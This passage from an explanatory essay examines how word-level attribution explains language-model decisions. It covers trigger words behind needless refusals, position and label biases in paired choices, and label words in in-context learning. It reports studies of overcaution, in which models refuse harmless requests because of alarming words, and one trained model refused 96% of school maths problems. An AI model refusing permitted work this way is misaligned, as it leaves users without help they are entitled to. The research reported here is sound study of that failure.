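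Zhang and colleagues had found a direction in the models' internal states (a particular pattern of change in the numbers) along which alarming words shift the state just before the answer begins. Larger shifts go with more refusals. They used this direction to pick the word, rather than picking it by eye or by gradient norm. They deleted each word in turn, and also some pairs of neighbouring words, and chose the one whose deletion moved the state furthest from refusal. The 3 to 28 points are therefore the effect of a word selected for its influence, and the average alarming word probably has less effect.

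It is less certain that the synonyms preserved the request. Two outside language models compared the versions. One accepted 61% of the synonym replacements as the same request, and the other accepted 79%. They accepted 86% and 97% of the inert edits. Among the pairs that the stricter judge accepted, the effect was 2 to 16 points. Some of the original 28 points may therefore come from synonyms that made the request milder, although the accepted pairs may also have had less alarming words to begin with. No human annotators checked the meanings.

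Another experiment used harmless prompts that most of the models refuse. The researchers chose the word separately for each model, based on that model's internal reactions to a large vocabulary, which they had measured beforehand. The last column below is derived from their figures.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Points removed, selected word | Points removed, inert word | Share of refusals left |
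|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1% | 14.5 | 3.6 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9% | 24.6 | 1.8 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9% | 27.8 | 3.7 | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7% | 23.2 | 2.3 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7% | 28.7 | 5.0 | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 | 59% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9% | 26.1 | 2.3 | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1% | 20.4 | 3.3 | 58% |

More than half of the refusals remained in every model. This limits how much a single word can explain, but it does not show that the remaining refusals depended on the meaning of the request. The prompts come from a collection designed to look harmful, and many probably contain several alarming words, so a second one could still cause a refusal after the first was replaced. Replacing all the alarming words in a prompt, with an equal number of inert edits as the control, would help show whether the remaining refusals depended on those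 words or on the meaning of the request.

Which word was replaced mattered more than which synonym replaced it. A random synonym from the same list of suggestions lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points, and the one chosen by the internal measurements lowered it by a further 2 to 8. Most of the effect therefore does not depend on one unusually reassuring replacement. Changes in meaning are a bigger worry here, because the outside judges accepted only 33% and 53% of these replacements as the same request. Among the pairs the stricter judge accepted, refusal still fell by 5 to 19 points.

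### Little of the effect comes from direct attention

In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) attributed needless refusals to "over-attention" to words like "kill". Wu and colleagues later used similar language, and reported that the flow of information from "dangerous" and "explode" is concentrated in the first 15 layers. Their measure multiplies attention weights by gradients and takes the absolute value, so it has no sign either.

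Zhang and colleagues tested the role of attention in Qwen3.5-4B. They added either an alarming word or a neutral word of similar length to the same prompts and traced the resulting difference in the model's internal state just before the answer. The alarming words received no more attention than the neutral ones. Attention heads attending directly to the word contributed about 1% of the shift towards refusal. The layers that process each position separately contributed 73%, nearly all of it in the later part of the network.

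Information about the word can reach the end of the prompt by several routes, so the 1% does not measure its full influence. Most of this model's layers carry information between positions by a mechanism other than standard attention, and that mechanism accounted for another 24% of the shift. The information can also travel through intermediate positions. For this one model, the result rules out the idea that alarming words cause refusals by attracting unusually large attention weights. An attention heatmap would probably not show most of the cause.

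### How much of the shortcut explanation survives

There is now good evidence that individual words cause some needless refusals, mainly from Zhang and colleagues' controlled replacements. Their study did not include Llama 3.1 8B, the model Wu and colleagues analysed. The closest relative they tested, Llama-3.2-3B, showed the smallest drop in percentage points, but it had few refusals to begin with, and the replacement removed about two fifths of them.

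Some evidence also supports calling the words a superficial cue. If a request means the same thing with either of two words, but the model refuses one version more often, the shared meaning cannot explain the difference. On the accepted pairs, that difference was real but moderate. *Refuse without Refusal* suggests a possible source of this sensitivity. It divides the refusals used in safety training into a stock apology and an explanation of why the request is a problem. Training on the explanations alone led to fewer needless refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, which suggests that the stock apologies teach models to react to cues such as "shoot".

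The phrase "rather than understanding" is the weak part of the claim. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues added highly alarming words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to the end of 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. It apparently interpreted the prompt as a whole, though poorly, and took the odd word as a change in the request.

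Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model may represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. They computed three models' average internal states for harmful requests the models refused and for harmless requests they answered, then compared these averages with the states for harmless requests the models wrongly refused. At the last word of the request, the wrongly refused requests mostly resembled the average for answered harmless requests, but at the end of the formatting markers that follow, just before the answer, they resembled the average for refused harmful ones. Resemblance to an average is only a correlation, and the groups overlap. But if the pattern is right, the failure in these cases lies between recognising that a request is harmless and deciding to answer it. A large gradient norm on "dangerous" would not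 show this, because the word might affect either stage.

Refusals can also occur without any alarming word. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained a Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests, with ordinary harmless requests mixed in, then tested it on versions of the training requests from which GPT-4o had removed everything harmful. One asked how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely. The model refused 71% of these requests, up from 4% before the training. When the researchers reworded them to be less like the originals, the rate fell to 45%. Resemblance to the refused examples evidently mattered, but this kind of training can also make a model refuse almost anything. One version of the model refused 96% of school maths problems.

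None of these studies tests whether gradient norms identify the words that cause refusals. Wu and colleagues could test this with their existing 582 prompts. They could replace the highest-scoring word in one copy of each prompt with a synonym, replace a low-scoring word in another copy, and sample ten answers to each version and to the original. That would take 17,460 answers from a fairly small model. If replacing the high-scoring words lowered the refusal rate clearly more than replacing the low-scoring ones, gradient norms would be a useful way to find candidate triggers. If both edits had the same effect, the high score on "dangerous" would not help explain why the model refused.

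## Exchanging the sides: separating what a word says from where it stands

Replacing a word shows the effect of changing the word while its position stays the same. When a model chooses between two options, its choice can also depend on their order and on the letters or numbers that often label them. If a prompt always lists the criminals second and the model tends to pick whichever option comes first, it will tend to choose the other group for a reason unrelated to crime. The word "Criminal" may still get a large relevance score because it is in the position that the model tends to reject.

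A symmetry check presents the same choice twice, swapping the positions of the two options the second time. If the model chooses by content, it picks the same option both times, but if it chooses by position, its pick changes after the swap.

### Averaging over both orders

Goel and colleagues built this exchange into their Moral Machine model. Their network f takes two groups, O0 and O1, and produces a score for preferring the one in second place. They calculate the probability of favouring O1 as

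p = ½ [s(f(O0, O1)) + 1 − s(f(O1, O0))]

where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a probability. The first term is the probability of choosing O1 when it is in second place. In the other term the groups have traded places, so s(f(O1, O0)) is the probability of choosing O0, and subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of choosing O1 again. The average is the same whichever group comes first.

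They averaged partly because of the raw model's "lack of symmetry", but they don't report how large it was or which side it favoured. The network's design allows such asymmetry, since 16 of the 64 numbers for each token encode the side, and training can put them to any use. The data may also have encouraged the model to favour the left, which would often have been a good guess. By the character weights that Goel and colleagues extracted from the model, the right-hand group had the higher total value in only 22.3% of real dilemmas.

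Suppose a model picks the second slot with probability 0.35 when the order is Man, Criminal, and 0.45 when it is Criminal, Man.

| Order | First slot chosen | Second slot chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, Criminal | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| Criminal, Man | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 55% |

Across both orders, the model chooses the man 55% of the time, a label effect of 5 points, and the first slot 60% of the time, a place effect of 10 points. Adding these effects gives the man a probability of 50 + 5 + 10 = 65% in first place and 50 + 5 − 10 = 45% in second. A researcher who used only the first order would report that the model favours the man by 15 points, while one who used only the second would report that it favours the criminal by 5.

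The averaging formula gives ½ (0.35 + 1 − 0.45) = 0.45 for the criminal and so 0.55 for the man. This removes the place effect, but the average doesn't show how large it was. A model that chose the man 55% of the time in either order would also get 0.55, as would a model with a place effect of 45 points that chose him every time when he came first and 10% of the time when he came second. Papers that report the average should therefore also report the result for each order.

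Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a general version of this calculation. If p₊ is the probability of choosing the man in first place and p₋ the probability of choosing him in second place, then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

Here z measures the preference for the man, and b measures the preference for the first slot. In the example, z is 0.10 and b is 0.20, twice the effects above, because this scale runs from −1 to 1.

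Huang, who tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas, also found large place effects where a model was nearly undecided and almost none where it had a clear preference. This is expected if the first slot adds a fixed amount to the score before s turns it into a probability. If the model in the example had a strong preference for the man, with an average score of 4, the same 0.41 that the first slot adds there would move his probability only between 0.973 and 0.988, a place effect of less than one point. A small place effect on easy choices is therefore weak evidence that place will not affect a model's hard ones.

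### Relevance scores need a target that moves with the sides

The "1 −" in the averaging formula ensures that both terms are about O1. Relevance scores averaged over two orders need the same adjustment. To see why, take the hand-worked model from earlier, which scores the second group over the first as w(second) − w(first), with w = 1 for a man and 0.2 for a criminal. Now add a lean of 0.3 towards the first slot, carried by whichever token is there, much as the Moral Machine model stores the side inside each token. With a zero baseline, the scores are:

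| Order | Target | "Man" | "Criminal" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, Criminal | Sparing the criminal | −1.3 | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| Criminal, Man | Sparing the man | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average of these two | Mixed | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.3 |
| Criminal, Man | Sparing the criminal | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average of the first and fourth rows | Sparing the criminal | −1.15 | +0.35 | −0.8 |

The first two rows use the model's raw output, which is its preference for the second slot, so it refers to a different person in each order. Averaging the two rows cancels the evidence about the two people and leaves only the lean towards the first slot, divided equally between the words. The exchange was meant to remove that lean. Reversing the target as well as the sides gives the correct total of −0.8, the model's preference without the lean.

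Clipped scores, like those behind the 0.27 for "Criminal", can't cancel in this way, so without a reversal they mix the evidence for the two groups.

Even with the right target, the scores of individual words still include some of the place effect. "Criminal" would score +0.2 if the model had no lean, but it scores +0.2 in second place and +0.5 in first, for an average of +0.35. The separate scores are more informative than the average because the difference between them, 0.3, is the lean. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) proves that if an exchange leaves a model's output unchanged, gradient and Integrated Gradients scores move with the parts of the input. So if the target follows the group and the baseline is the same on both sides, a word's score changes with its place only if the model treats the two places differently.

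### How large place effects are

When language models choose between job candidates, a candidate's position can affect the choice more than gender does. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model received every pair twice, with the names swapped between the CVs. Over 30,690 valid decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first candidate 63.5% of the time. Measured from an even 50% split, the position effect was 13.5 percentage points, about twice the gender effect of 6.9 points. Twenty-one of the models significantly favoured the first candidate, and one favoured the second.

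The exchange measures the effect of gender well, because each CV appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's. It measures the effect of position less well in a single pair. If only the names switched places, as Rozado's description suggests, a model could pick the first candidate both times because that CV was better. Over 700 random pairs per model, such differences in CV quality should largely even out.

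Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found much larger place effects in three older models. They first compared candidates of the same gender to find out which place each model favoured, then tested pairs of a man and a woman. These are the results at temperature 0, the setting at which a model gives its most likely answer with almost no randomness:

| Model | Favoured place won, same gender | Favoured place won, man and woman |
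|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2% | 72.3% |

GPT-4o-mini's choices depended almost entirely on position. Gender had a clearer influence in Llama 3 8B, where the favoured position won 17 points less often when the candidates differed in gender, but position still mattered more. Yin and colleagues deliberately used candidates of similar quality, which makes large position effects more likely. The favoured position also changed with quality. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first of two excellent CVs but the second of two weaker ones, so a total over all CVs would understate the effect of position.

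A label can still have influence when the same slot wins in both orders. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with two options that a model values at 5 and 5.1, plus a bonus of 0.2 for coming first. The first option always wins, so each option wins 50% of the time across the two orders, which hides the small preference. When they add random variation of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first option's value, the better option wins 62.5% of the time. In their experiments with wall colours, the models picked the same slot at least 98% of the time at temperature 0 in all twelve combinations of model and colour quality. At temperature 1, where answers vary more, eight of the twelve showed a significant preference for one colour. A symmetry check should therefore use probabilities or repeated samples instead of one answer per order.

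Some newer results may be less reassuring than they look, because an even total can hide position effects that point in opposite directions on different items. In *PerSo* (2026), 15 models chose between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three preferred the second, at 60% to 65.5%. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the answer options on a social bias test and measured how often a model declined to answer. Using a single fixed arrangement misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the items switched between an answer and an abstention depending on the arrangement.

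The opposite mistake is to treat every contradiction as a place effect. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked models which of two qualities a future update should improve, once in each order. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed nearly half of their clear choices when the options were swapped. A model picking at random would do so on half of the pairs. Distinguishing a place effect from random choice requires checking whether the contradictory answers mostly favour the same slot, or whether they recur when the model answers the same prompts again. Yazan counts each contradiction as a tie, which keeps the ranking from favouring either slot but pulls the scores towards 50%.

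*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found contradictions in how five models ranked seven moral principles. The models compared two short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating a different principle, and had to name the worse act. The researchers covered all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity, in both orders. They read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the contradictions. Exchanging the descriptions changed the ranking or the contradictions within it for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other.

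This is a strict test, because one close pair that shifts from 51% to 49% can change a ranking of seven principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels. The models also answered without reasoning first, which may have affected the results. In Huang's study, maximum reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the last option from 0.13 to 0.02, on a scale where 1 means that position alone determines the choice.

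Wasson and colleagues also show that an average can mislead. When they averaged over both orders and all severity levels, four of the five models had nearly identical rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking did not appear in any of the twelve separate sets that went into the average. Order is not the only cause of this mismatch, because the average also combines different levels of severity. But someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that these three models have a stable moral hierarchy.

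### A "criminal" probe without an exchange

Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, studied the label "Criminal" in six language models. Each of their 50 dilemmas makes the model choose between a group of criminals and another group, such as women. The table shows the average probability the paper reports for the "Criminal" option. The distilled models learned from the written reasoning of a much larger model.

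| Model | Type | Probability of choosing "Criminal" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 4B | Small | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Small | 87.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Larger | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Larger | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 58.6% |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that small models are biased against criminals, that larger models suppress this bias and that distillation brings it back. However, they don't report exchanging the sides. Their example prompt lists two criminals first, as "Choice 0", and two women second, as "Choice 1". For the distilled models, they calculate

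P(Criminal) = P("0") / (P("0") + P("1"))

which is correct only if the criminals are always Choice 0. A model that answered "0" to everything would then appear to choose the criminals every time. Qwen 2.5 4B had a probability of 100% on all 50 prompts, which is what such a model would produce. Varying the other group from prompt to prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the criminals keep their place.

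When the choices appear in only one order, the effect of the label can't be separated from the effect of its place. Llama 3.2 3B chose the criminals, who were Choice 0, 87.3% of the time, 37.3 points above an even split. If it still gave Choice 0 a probability of 87.3% after the sides were exchanged, the whole effect would come from the place or the digit. If that probability fell to 12.7%, the whole effect would come from the label. The published figure fits either result or anything in between. The pattern across the six models might therefore show how they treat criminals, or only how strongly each one leans towards "0".

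The direction of the supposed bias is also unclear. In the example prompt, the model chooses which group the car should save, so choosing the criminals spares them. Aggarwal and colleagues define criminal bias as consistently selecting the other group, but they treat a high probability of "Criminal" as bias. By their own definition, the small models would favour criminals, and Llama 3.1 8B would be the most biased.

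The figures for different types of model are not on the same scale either. For the distilled models, they are shares of the combined probability of "0" and "1", but for the others they are shares of the probability of all possible next tokens. A model that gives "0" a probability of 0.8% might give "1" only 1%, and the figure for "0" would then be 44% on the scale used for the distilled models. Part of the jump from Llama 3.1 8B to its distilled version could therefore come from the change of scale.

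These problems also affect the analysis of the models' internals. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend more to the criminals than to the other group, switched them off and measured the change in P(Criminal). The largest change among the top heads was 1.8 percentage points. But if the criminals are always listed first and labelled "0", a head that tracks the first option or promotes the digit 0 would pass the same test.

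A better version of the probe would need only 400 prompts per model. Researchers could exchange the groups, exchange the digits separately, and ask whom to save in half of the prompts and whom to sacrifice in the other half. This would give eight versions of each dilemma.

### When the same side wins in both orders

A symmetry check removes only influences that stay in place when the content moves. A label, such as a letter or number, can stay with the position or move with the content. In the prompts of Wasson and colleagues, the first description is always "Situation 1", so averaging over both orders cancels any preference for the number or the position. In an experiment by Rozado, the label moved with the content. He replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B", and exchanged their positions. The models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, although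 they couldn't see anybody's gender. Someone who looked only at which CVs won would have seen a slight preference for men. The difference disappeared when Rozado gave each letter to men and women equally often.

Such preferences for letters are common. *GYROval* (2026) describes earlier work in which an option's label mattered more than its position, and other work in which 43 models favored "A" even when the options were in random order.

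Exchanging the sides can also leave an answer's role, such as affirming or denying, tied to its content. Huang asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it, using neutral labels instead of "yes" and "no". After balancing order, labels and wording, he found that GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning still had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whichever question he asked. A conventional comparison of yes-or-no questions had shown almost nothing, because it couldn't separate this tendency from the model's reaction to the answer words. In a dilemma about criminals, a model might name the criminals both when asked whom to save and when asked whom to sacrifice. Reversing the question would reveal this, but exchanging the groups would not.

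A symmetric choice also doesn't show that the label has a fixed value for the model. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models choose which of two Moral Machine characters to sacrifice, using both orders, four wordings and random labels. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Contradictions of this kind remained in every model when the researchers analysed each order and wording separately. So even if a model spares the man over the criminal from both sides, it might still sacrifice someone it prefers to the man when the alternative is the criminal.

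An exchange also moves the whole word, including its spelling, its frequency in ordinary text and its number of tokens. If a model rejects "Criminal" on both sides, the cause could be the word's meaning or any of these other properties.

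## Whether the meaning of the word does any work

Renaming "Criminal" to "Category 7" in the Moral Machine model would leave every weight and output unchanged, along with the relevance score of 0.27 and the average effect of −0.10. The model receives each category as a row of 32 learned numbers, and the name is used only for printing results. Only the analyst's sentence would change, to say that Category 7 mainly drove the decision.

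The data support the new sentence exactly as well as the old one. The score is evidence that an input slot mattered, and readers infer that the model uses the concept because they recognize the word. Renaming leaves even less of another conclusion, in which Goel and colleagues suggest that the model "identifies criminal status early via character embeddings" (the embeddings are those rows of numbers). After the renaming, the conclusion is that the model identifies Category 7 by the numbers stored for Category 7, and the same is true of every category.

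The slot is connected to criminals through the training data, which record what players did when the game showed them a criminal. The model learned its numbers for this slot from those choices. If a programmer swapped the names "Criminal" and "Girl" in the printed list, the model would stay the same, but the results would be false because they would report a penalty on girls that players had given to criminals. Whether a name is right therefore depends on where the data came from, and the score can't be used to check this. The data also don't record whether players were thinking of guilt, danger or something else, so at most the model could learn that they spared criminals less often.

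### McDermott's test

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers who named parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. His best-known example, quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott held that this researcher is begging the question "until proven innocent", and that he should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding.

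Many programs of that time stored knowledge as a network of named nodes, for example by linking HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND with a connection called IS-A. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, recounts McDermott's test, which was to replace such names with meaningless symbols. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the program contains only the claim that happiness is a G1073, which he thought "looks much more dubious". The names of connections need the same treatment. According to a summary in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, McDermott spent three pages on the misuse of "is a" alone.

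Trained models do better on this test than those programs did. The test removes only the part of a claim that depended on the name. HAPPINESS was linked only to other names, whereas Category 7 keeps its effect of −0.10 and its connection with the players' choices.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, applied a modern version of it to a common method for finding knowledge inside language models. The method predicts people's descriptions of things, such as that a dog is an animal, from the numbers a model stores for the word. Researchers often treat good predictions as evidence that the model has this knowledge. When Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced the true categories in one dataset with random ones, the F1 score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

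This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score covers all kinds of properties and they changed only the categories. They also write that randomly shuffled properties scored nearly the same as real ones, but their figures for this dataset are 0.10 for shuffled and 0.25 for real. The method did find something in the real descriptions that was missing from the shuffled ones, though it wasn't sensitive to whether the categories were correct.

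### What label words collect from examples

A language model also receives each token as an entry in a numbered list, so relabelling the list would change nothing either. But the model learned the numbers it uses to represent "criminal" from a huge amount of text, and they reflect how people use the word. Typing "foo" instead gives the model different numbers with different associations, so McDermott's test becomes an experiment whose result is not obvious in advance.

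Researchers have mostly run this experiment on prompts that contain solved examples. Such a prompt might list several film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and end with a new review for the model to label. Models can often learn a task from such examples without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, found high relevance scores on the label words in these prompts. They scored connections between positions rather than single words. For layer l, the scores are

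I = | Σ A × ∂L/∂A |

where A contains the attention weights of one head, L is the model's error on the answer, and the sum runs over the heads in the layer. The entry I(i, j) estimates how much the flow of information from word j to word i matters. Because of the absolute value, it has no sign. Wang and colleagues averaged these entries over three groups of connections:

- S_wp: from the preceding text to the label words
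- S_pq: from the label words to the final position, where the model gives its answer
- S_ww: all other connections

They used GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, on four tasks. In the early layers S_wp was high and S_pq low, while in the later layers S_pq was the highest of the three. They proposed that label words first collect information from the examples, and that the model later uses it to make its prediction.

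Part of this pattern follows from how a transformer works. In the last layer, only the final position can still affect the answer, so connections to all other positions have a gradient of zero. S_wp must therefore be zero there, and S_ww is an average of mostly zeros. Comparing S_pq with the flow from other words to the final position would have been fairer.

The blocking experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues stopped the label words from attending to any earlier text in five layers, then checked how often the model still chose the same label and how much its five most likely next words changed. Blocking the first five layers had by far the largest effect. Blocking the last five layers made little difference, as did blocking random other words. In one news example, the predicted label remained "World", but the top five no longer included "Technology" or "Politics" and now began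 with a line break and "The". The researchers report similar results when the labels had no relation to the task, so a label position can collect useful information even if the word's meaning is irrelevant.

Another of their experiments separates the word from what its position has collected. They took away the examples and kept either the label words as plain text or the internal states that the model had computed at those words from the full prompt. All the reduced versions also kept the formatting, such as "Review:". These are the averages for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters:

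| What the model received before the new text | Same label as with the full prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full examples | 100% | 57% |
| Label words as text | 53% | 41% |
| Internal states at the label words | 89% | 56% |
| Internal states at random other words | 49% | 32% |
| The same, best of 20 random sets | 71% | 52% |

The words alone were a poor substitute for the examples, but the states at the same positions worked almost as well as the full prompt. A high score on "Positive" may therefore mostly reflect the review before it. The best random set also did fairly well, so label words are not the only positions that hold this information.

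Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out what label positions store in three newer models with three to four billion parameters. Many of their prompts use arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. The internal state at a label encodes which label it is and which class of sentence came before it. To test this, they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept the original label. In one set of prompts, this lowered the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 18. Using a different sentence of the same class changed the odds by only about 8%.

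### Flipped labels and arbitrary symbols

Testing whether a label's meaning also matters requires changing the labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) paired the example texts with labels at random, so that a glowing review was as likely to be followed by "Negative" as by "Positive". For nearly all models, this lowered performance by no more than five percentage points. When they used random English words as labels, performance fell by a further 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label from the text. They concluded that the examples mainly show a model the possible answers, the kind of text and the format. Familiar labels seemed to matter a good deal, even though matching them to the right texts hardly did.

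Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, objected that accuracy greatly understates how much random labels hurt performance. They measured the probabilities models gave to the correct labels, and used as many examples as fit in the prompt. By this measure, random labels made Llama 2 70B worse on all nine tasks. They also had models identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, and showed that models can learn a pairing they could not have seen in training.

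Flipped labels, unlike random ones, give a model a rule to learn. If every positive review is labeled "Negative" and vice versa, a model that follows the examples will give the opposite answer to one that follows the meaning of the words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 16 examples per class. When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the examples 77.5% of the time. Small models barely changed their answers. They also lost much more accuracy than large ones when "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the usual labels. So the meaning of a label can determine one model's answers and have little influence on another's, even for the same prompt.

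The title of Krishna Kumar's later paper, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), claims that small models cannot flip their labels. The paper tests eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them up to eight examples. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so even a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would have a rate of zero.

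The accuracy figures are more informative. On film reviews, flipping the labels in the examples lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 92.5% to 47.4%, so slightly more than half of its answers followed the examples. Accuracy fell by only 5 to 10 points with one example but by over 40 with eight, and more examples might have lowered it further. On a task with four news topics, the flipped examples disrupted the model's answers without teaching it the new rule: 43.9% matched the true topic, 20.8% the flipped one, and the remaining 35% neither.

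Gao and Gao divided the influence of a label into a part that follows the examples and a part that follows the meaning of the word. They presented each prompt with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and again with the two words exchanged. Their measure, the margin, is the logarithm of how much more probable the model finds the label that the examples call for than the other label. With natural labels, examples and meaning favour the same answer, and with exchanged labels they compete. This gives

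R = ½ (natural margin + exchanged margin)

P = ½ (natural margin − exchanged margin)

where R is the part that follows the examples and P the part that follows the meaning. These are their results for four sizes of Qwen3, before any training to follow instructions:

| Parameters | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | Examples (R) | Meaning (P) | "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
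| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 1.62 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.43 |

In the smallest model, the word's meaning and the examples contribute almost equally to the margin, so swapping the words cancels the effect of the examples. In the largest model, meaning makes up 42% of the margin with natural labels. Meaning therefore has a large effect in these models, at least for simple distinctions such as animals against food or English against Spanish. Instruction training made both contributions about two and a half times larger in the 4-billion-parameter model and left their ratio almost unchanged.

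The last column shows a problem with using arbitrary symbols as a test. If "foo" and "bar" removed only the meaning, their margin should equal R, but it is much smaller in every model. In the 4-billion model, replacing natural words with symbols lowers the margin by 3.78, of which only 2.52 is due to meaning. Familiar words evidently also make the examples easier to use. Gao and Gao found that many more attention heads help copy a word like "animal" to the output than an arbitrary token. An analyst who replaces "Criminal" with "foo" and sees a large change should therefore not attribute all of it to the meaning of "Criminal". Swapping two familiar words avoids most of this problem.

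A similar test is possible with a language model that reads Moral Machine dilemmas as prose. The prompt would first state that in this text "criminal" means a doctor and "doctor" means someone convicted of a crime. If the model still spared the people labelled "doctor", the word's usual associations would be outweighing the stated meaning, whereas if it switched to sparing those labelled "criminal", the stated meaning would be stronger. Running the same dilemmas with the normal definitions would allow the same calculation of R and P.

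### How people read highlighted words

Readers of a heatmap bring their own associations too. In the experiment with randomly coloured words described earlier, Schuff and colleagues collected 7,500 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how important a word was to the model. Colour had by far the strongest influence, with an F statistic (a measure of how clearly an effect stands out from the noise) of 729, compared with 4.4 for a word's colour rank within its sentence, 4.2 for word length and 1.6 for emotional tone. These figures don't convert into points on the rating scale, but the paper's plots also show a much larger effect for colour.

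The smaller effects still matter for label words. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. They were also higher for strongly positive or negative words, probably because people partly rated what they themselves considered important. One participant rated a full stop only 3 out of 7 although it was red, because it was unclear to them why a full stop would matter. "Criminal" has eight letters and a strongly negative meaning, so readers of a heatmap may think it somewhat more important than its colour warrants. "Man" is short and neutral, so they may underrate it.

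Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with German sentences and with real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, while emotional tone had a significant effect in only one of the two that tested it. They also showed the scores as bars above the words. This eliminated the effect of word length, because every bar had the same width, but did not remove most of the other biases.

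Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, confirmed the effect of word length with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia. They also found that the colours of neighbouring words had a weak effect on how important a word seemed. With random colours, a strongly coloured word such as "New" could make "York" seem more important, but a strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With real scores, the pattern for left and right neighbours was different. The F statistics for the neighbour effects were at most 1.5, compared with 581 for colour and 16 for word length.

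People therefore seem to read the colours themselves fairly well. But participants in these studies judged how important a word was, not why the model made its decision, so the studies don't measure how far a label word leads readers to infer a reason. Researchers could use the renaming to measure this. They could show one group a score of 0.27 for "Criminal" and another group the same score for "Category 7", tell both that the category comes from a list of character types, and ask why the model decided as it did. Any difference between the groups' answers would then come from the name.

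## What would show that the model reasons with the concept

A model could pass every test described so far if it had only learned a penalty on "criminal" and a few similar words. Removing the word would change the model's output, a synonym would have the same effect as the original word, and moving the word to the other side of the dilemma would move the effect with it.

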